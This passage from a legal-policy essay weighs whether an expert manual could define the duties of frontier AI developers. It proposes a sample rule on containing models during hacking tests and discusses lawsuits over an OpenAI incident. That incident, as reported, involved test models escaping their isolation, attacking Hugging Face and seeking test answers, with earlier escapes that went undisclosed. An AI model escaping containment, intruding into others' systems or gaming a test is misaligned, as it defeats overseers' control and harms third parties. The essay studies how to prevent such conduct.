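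The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, has a project that is much closer to a manual for developers. The institute is best known for its restatements of American law, which courts often follow. In the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Mark Geistfeld, the law professor in charge, said there were not yet enough court decisions to restate. The institute therefore chose to write "principles" instead, a form it uses mainly to advise legislatures, agencies and private organisations, though courts may also use them where there is little established law.

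Geistfeld has since said that the project's question is "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require" (Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026)). But two careful lawyers can adapt the same rule differently. The work is also slow. The institute approved the project in October 2024, and its advisers were still meeting to discuss a draft in June 2026 (American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). The law firm Ballard Spahr expects courts to face these questions long before the final volume appears.

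The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it leaves out many harms that a runaway model might cause, such as copying private data. The International Law Association also has a committee on AI and technology law, which held a session on its role in AI governance in July 2026 (ITU's *From Fragmentation to Coherence*). None of these projects is a general manual on what frontier developers must do.

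### What such a text could restate

Talita Dias, who co-wrote the handbook on national cyber positions, and Rashmin Sagoo argued in Just Security in 2024 that most international rules are general or flexible enough to accommodate new technology. This is a good argument for applying states' existing duties to AI, but it helps less with companies, whose duties come mostly from national law.

| Source of duties | Whom it binds | What a manual could restate | Where it would start proposing |
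|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | States | A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights | What a state must make its AI developers do |
| Negligence | Companies, under national law | A company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury | Which tests and safeguards count as reasonable care |
| Product liability | Manufacturers and sellers | A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product | Whether a model is a product, and what makes it defective |
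| Human rights | States | States must protect people from abuses by companies | Nearly everything addressed to companies |

The duty in the first row comes from the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice also held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. Rule 6 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same duty to cyber operations. However, the experts did not think the duty required states to take general preventive measures, and some governments doubt that it is binding in cyberspace. A manual rule requiring the United States to inspect AI laboratories before anything went wrong would therefore be a proposal for new law.

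Negligence is the most promising source of liability. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, that defends negligence as the main legal basis for holding developers liable because it is broad and flexible. However, a developer is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and it may argue that nobody could have predicted what an autonomous agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not accept this excuse just because the chain of events was new or obscure. A well-known manual that described a danger could make it hard for a developer to call that danger unforeseeable, even if no company had endorsed the manual.

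Product liability is less settled. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI system is a product or a service. A court may answer that question in a suit over ChatGPT that Florida's attorney general filed in June 2026, which claims both negligence and strict liability (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes a bill for state legislatures that would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. The Future of Life Institute published it openly as a proposal. An expert group that stated the same thing as a black-letter rule would be claiming that courts had already decided the question.

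The main text on companies and human rights is the UN Guiding Principles of 2011, which ask companies to look for and address the harm they cause. They are soft law, so a manual that repeated them would restate a recommendation. Yuval Shany, co-author of the study of eleven cyber incidents, reports in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Institute for Ethics in AI) that the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote on 6 October 2026. Such resolutions don't bind states or companies either.

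A text that accurately described current law, and did nothing more, would be short because it would have to leave gaps in liability open. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct.

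### A sample rule on containing models during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

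Suppose a manual had contained the following rule. It is an illustration written for this example, not a quotation from any draft.

1. A developer must take reasonable care to keep a model under test from entering other people's computer systems without permission.
2. In tests of hacking ability, reasonable care includes cutting the test environment off from the internet, watching the agents while they run, and being able to stop them at once.
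3. If a model escapes, the developer should suspend similar tests until someone outside the testing team has confirmed that the fault is fixed.
4. The developer should warn the owner of any system the model entered within 24 hours of discovering the intrusion.

The change from "must" to "should" marks the point where the rule stops claiming to describe the law.

| Clause | Status | Applied to the break-in |
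|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasonable care | Mostly restatement | OpenAI already had a general duty of care, but its scope is uncertain because the harm was mainly to data |
| 2. Isolation and monitoring | Interpretation of clause 1 | OpenAI tried to isolate the test and failed; the length of the attack suggests that monitoring was inadequate |
| 3. Suspension after an escape | Proposal | It would have applied after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems |
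| 4. Warning the owner | Proposal | Compliance would depend on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion |

Clause 1 does more than restate existing law. American negligence law mostly protects people from injury and property damage, and often denies compensation for purely financial losses, so a company whose data has been copied may struggle to recover anything. Computer crime laws forbid unauthorised access, but they generally require intent, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted its models to attack anyone. The duty to prevent cross-border harm may not apply either, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York.

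Clause 3 is the most likely to have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had noticed the escape in May and followed the clause, it would have stopped similar tests and had someone else check the repair before July. But this clause is the furthest from existing law, and it would most disadvantage a company that follows it while its competitors keep testing. OpenAI could probably have accepted clause 4 with little disadvantage. A manual that only restated existing law would have contained just clause 1 and perhaps clause 2, which OpenAI could say it had tried to follow.

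### How four institutions could use the rule

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

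If the sample rule had existed, Bonta's lawyers could have asked an expert witness to testify that careful developers isolate such tests and suspend them after an escape. That testimony would have helped most against the reply that all the laboratories have the same problem. American courts don't treat common practice as a complete defence. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Outside experts can give a court a standard of care that doesn't depend on industry practice.

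A public promise would make the case easier still. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. If OpenAI had endorsed clause 3, he could compare its conduct with a specific commitment. Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies that plaintiffs may cite their AI policies and aspirational statements as evidence of the standard they should have met. Companies' lawyers know this, which is a reason to expect them to advise against endorsing a precise manual. A company that followed the manual, however, could cite its compliance in its defence.

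Bonta asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If each of the other 53 or more counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would start at 53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. The judge would have to specify those changes and could take them from clauses 2 and 3, which would incorporate those clauses into a court order binding only OpenAI.

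Courts usually act after something has gone wrong. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue in advance to stop a catastrophic risk. Regulators and prosecutors can ask questions earlier, and a manual would help them decide what to ask. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in and said it might have violated state and federal law (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena over what its attorney general called a lack of "adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The sample rule would have helped the attorneys general turn "adequate" into specific questions about who was watching the agents, how staff could stop them, and what OpenAI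 had done after earlier escapes.

But none of these officials could punish a company for ignoring the manual itself. In Europe, the AI Office could use clause 2 to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, but only if the AI Act covers models still in testing. That is disputed, and a manual cannot settle it because the Act's scope is set by the Act itself.

Insurers might eventually reinforce a manual, but they are unlikely to be the first to adopt one. An insurer could use the rule to set prices. Suppose it thinks a developer that follows the rule has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, and a developer that doesn't has a 3% chance. The expected claims are $5 million and $15 million a year, so the insurer could charge the first developer $10 million less, and the discount would be worth having if following the rule cost less than that. But nobody has enough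 claims data to choose between 1% and 3%, and the largest developers may prefer to pay for their own losses. Demand for insurance also depends on liability law, because a developer that does not have to compensate a company in Hugging Face's position has little reason to buy cover for such claims. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, another article that The ALI Adviser summarises, warns that a large expansion of liability would make it much more expensive to compensate victims through insurance.

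A government buyer could copy clauses 2 to 4 into a contract for AI services. The clauses would have to cover all of the supplier's tests, not just the product the government receives, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. A supplier may resist giving one customer a say in all its research. The government would also have to want such a clause. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over contract terms, which showed how hard a large customer can press a developer, but the dispute did not concern containing models in tests.

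### How the fields compare

| | State cyber operations | Private security | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would follow the text | All states, though far fewer run major operations | Hundreds of companies | Roughly a dozen companies |
| Power of buyers | None | High in Iraq and Afghanistan, where a few governments were major customers | Moderate; customers include businesses, consumers and governments |
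| Visibility of breaches | Low; victims may not know who attacked them | Mixed; shootings have witnesses, but few victims complain | Low inside the company, high once an outsider suffers harm |
| Rivalry | States want freedom to spy on and disrupt opponents | Companies compete on price | Companies race to release better models |
| Drafting time | About four years for each Tallinn Manual | About two years each for Montreux and the Code | Under a year for the EU Code; more than two so far for the American principles |
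| Pace of change | Fast techniques, slower legal questions | Slow | New models every few weeks |

With only a dozen developers, it is easier for each legal department to know that the others have read a manual, which coordination requires. An outside text may also carry less legal risk than an agreement among competitors. Companies that jointly promise to delay their models might have to defend themselves under antitrust law, while each can decide alone to follow independent experts' recommendations. Antitrust uncertainty was serious enough that in August 2026 Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane proposed a fix for collaboration on AI security. But a single refusal matters much more among 12 companies than among 700, particularly if a leading company refuses.

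The main reason to doubt that the private security results will carry over is that AI developers have different kinds of buyers. No single buyer has as much influence over OpenAI or Google as the State Department had over the companies guarding its diplomats. Banks, hospitals and governments could together have a similar effect if they all put the same clause in their contracts, and a manual would provide that clause. But a bank cares mainly about whether the product works safely in the bank, not about what an experimental model does to other people's servers.

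AI developers are closer to the cyber case in how visible their breaches are. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, notes that OpenAI, in its report on the July incident, admitted to earlier cheating, which became widely known only after a model had harmed an outside company. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the incidents in which it lost control. At that rate, reputation alone would keep it careful only if the harm to it from each disclosure were about three times its gain from a lax test.

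Outsiders' ability to check compliance could improve faster in AI than it did in the other two fields. No government lets outsiders watch its cyber operations, and ICoCA waited eleven years for its first field-based review. The permanent outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised would be far better placed to see whether a test environment is isolated. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more generally that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Much depends on whether the evaluators may publish what they find. If they report only to the company, a few more people will see whether it follows a manual's rules, but none of them will be able to enforce those rules.

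Rivalry is probably stronger among AI developers than among private security firms, because a developer that suspends tests may lose its lead and not just a few contracts. As with the voluntary commitments, developers would probably accept clause 4 more readily than clause 3.

The pace of change is a bigger problem for drafters of an AI manual than it was for earlier drafters. A group that began work in December 2026 and took as long as the first Tallinn experts would publish around the end of 2030. Clauses 1, 3 and 4 of the sample rule would still be useful by then because they don't depend on how models work, but clause 2 could become outdated as soon as models learn to escape an environment that everyone had thought secure. Drafters could publish the stable duties first and revise the technical measures every few months, though each revision would give companies another chance to lobby.

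### The case that a manual would gain influence

American product liability provides a better precedent than cyber operations or private security. Judges often treat the American Law Institute's restatements almost as law, although they are not. For several decades, manufacturers could be strictly liable for badly designed products as well as badly made ones. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that the institute's 1998 restatement replaced strict liability for design with a test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. A private text thus changed companies' legal risk without any company endorsing it.

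A manual on AI could take the same route. Courts already have to decide cases about AI developers, they have few precedents, and they can award damages. The Tallinn Manual had no comparable audience, because states rarely take each other to court over cyber attacks. An AI manual could influence a developer that was not convinced by its rules, as long as the developer's lawyers expected a judge to read it.

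This precedent is weaker than it looks. The institute has been writing restatements for about a century and usually works from thousands of decisions, while Geistfeld's reason for not restating the law on AI was that there were too few. Courts can also refuse to follow a restatement, as Pennsylvania's highest court did in 2014 when it declined to adopt the 1998 test. The institute's neutrality is also now disputed. ATRA, a lobby group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, accuses it in *American Law Institute* of using restatements to advance policy agendas. In February 2026 two senators, one from each party, demanded answers about mass resignations from its copyright project, according to a report reproduced by Currier (2026). A new group would face the same accusations, especially if it labelled a rule like clause 3 as existing law, and without the institute's history it would have less credibility.

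More realistically, courts would use a manual in a few cases where a general duty plainly exists and the parties disagree about what careful companies do. Negligence suits over physical injury fit this description well, but cases like Hugging Face's fit it less well until a court or legislature decides that the duty covers them.

### The case that it would excuse delay

A manual could displace stronger measures, several of which have already been proposed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Tsalidis and Weil want new liability rules. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, would require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products, partly because plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. A legislator who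 dislikes these ideas could say that leading experts are already clarifying the law. At the Singapore workshop, Simon Chesterman, a professor who studies AI regulation, described a "golden age" of discussions about AI governance that often lack meaningful enforcement. A manual could become another respected text that lacks it.

AI companies have a motive to encourage an expert manual. When California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would keep working with the attorney general to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". Such answers would be more convincing if all the leading developers had endorsed a manual. Their joint endorsement would also resemble the case in which Malhotra and colleagues found the largest drop in support for strict regulation, where every company in the industry took part.

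However, the suit went ahead even though OpenAI had made voluntary commitments and signed the European Code, and the commitments gave Bonta more statements to call deceptive. Prosecutors have less reason than legislators to be satisfied with a promise, because a broken promise can help them win. Koh also does not treat expert texts as a substitute for treaties. In the talk that Harvard Law School reported, he suggested that an agreement on autonomous weapons modelled on the treaty banning anti-personnel mines might be possible.

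The danger that companies will cite a manual against new laws is greatest in state legislatures, where binding rules have a real chance of passing. It depends partly on how the manual is drafted. Presenting contested duties as settled would make new laws seem unnecessary. If the manual kept to existing law, legislators could see how little of that law applies to a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The drafters could also list the missing rules and state that following the manual does not prove that a company took reasonable care. Companies would then find the manual less attractive to endorse, but also harder to cite against a bill.
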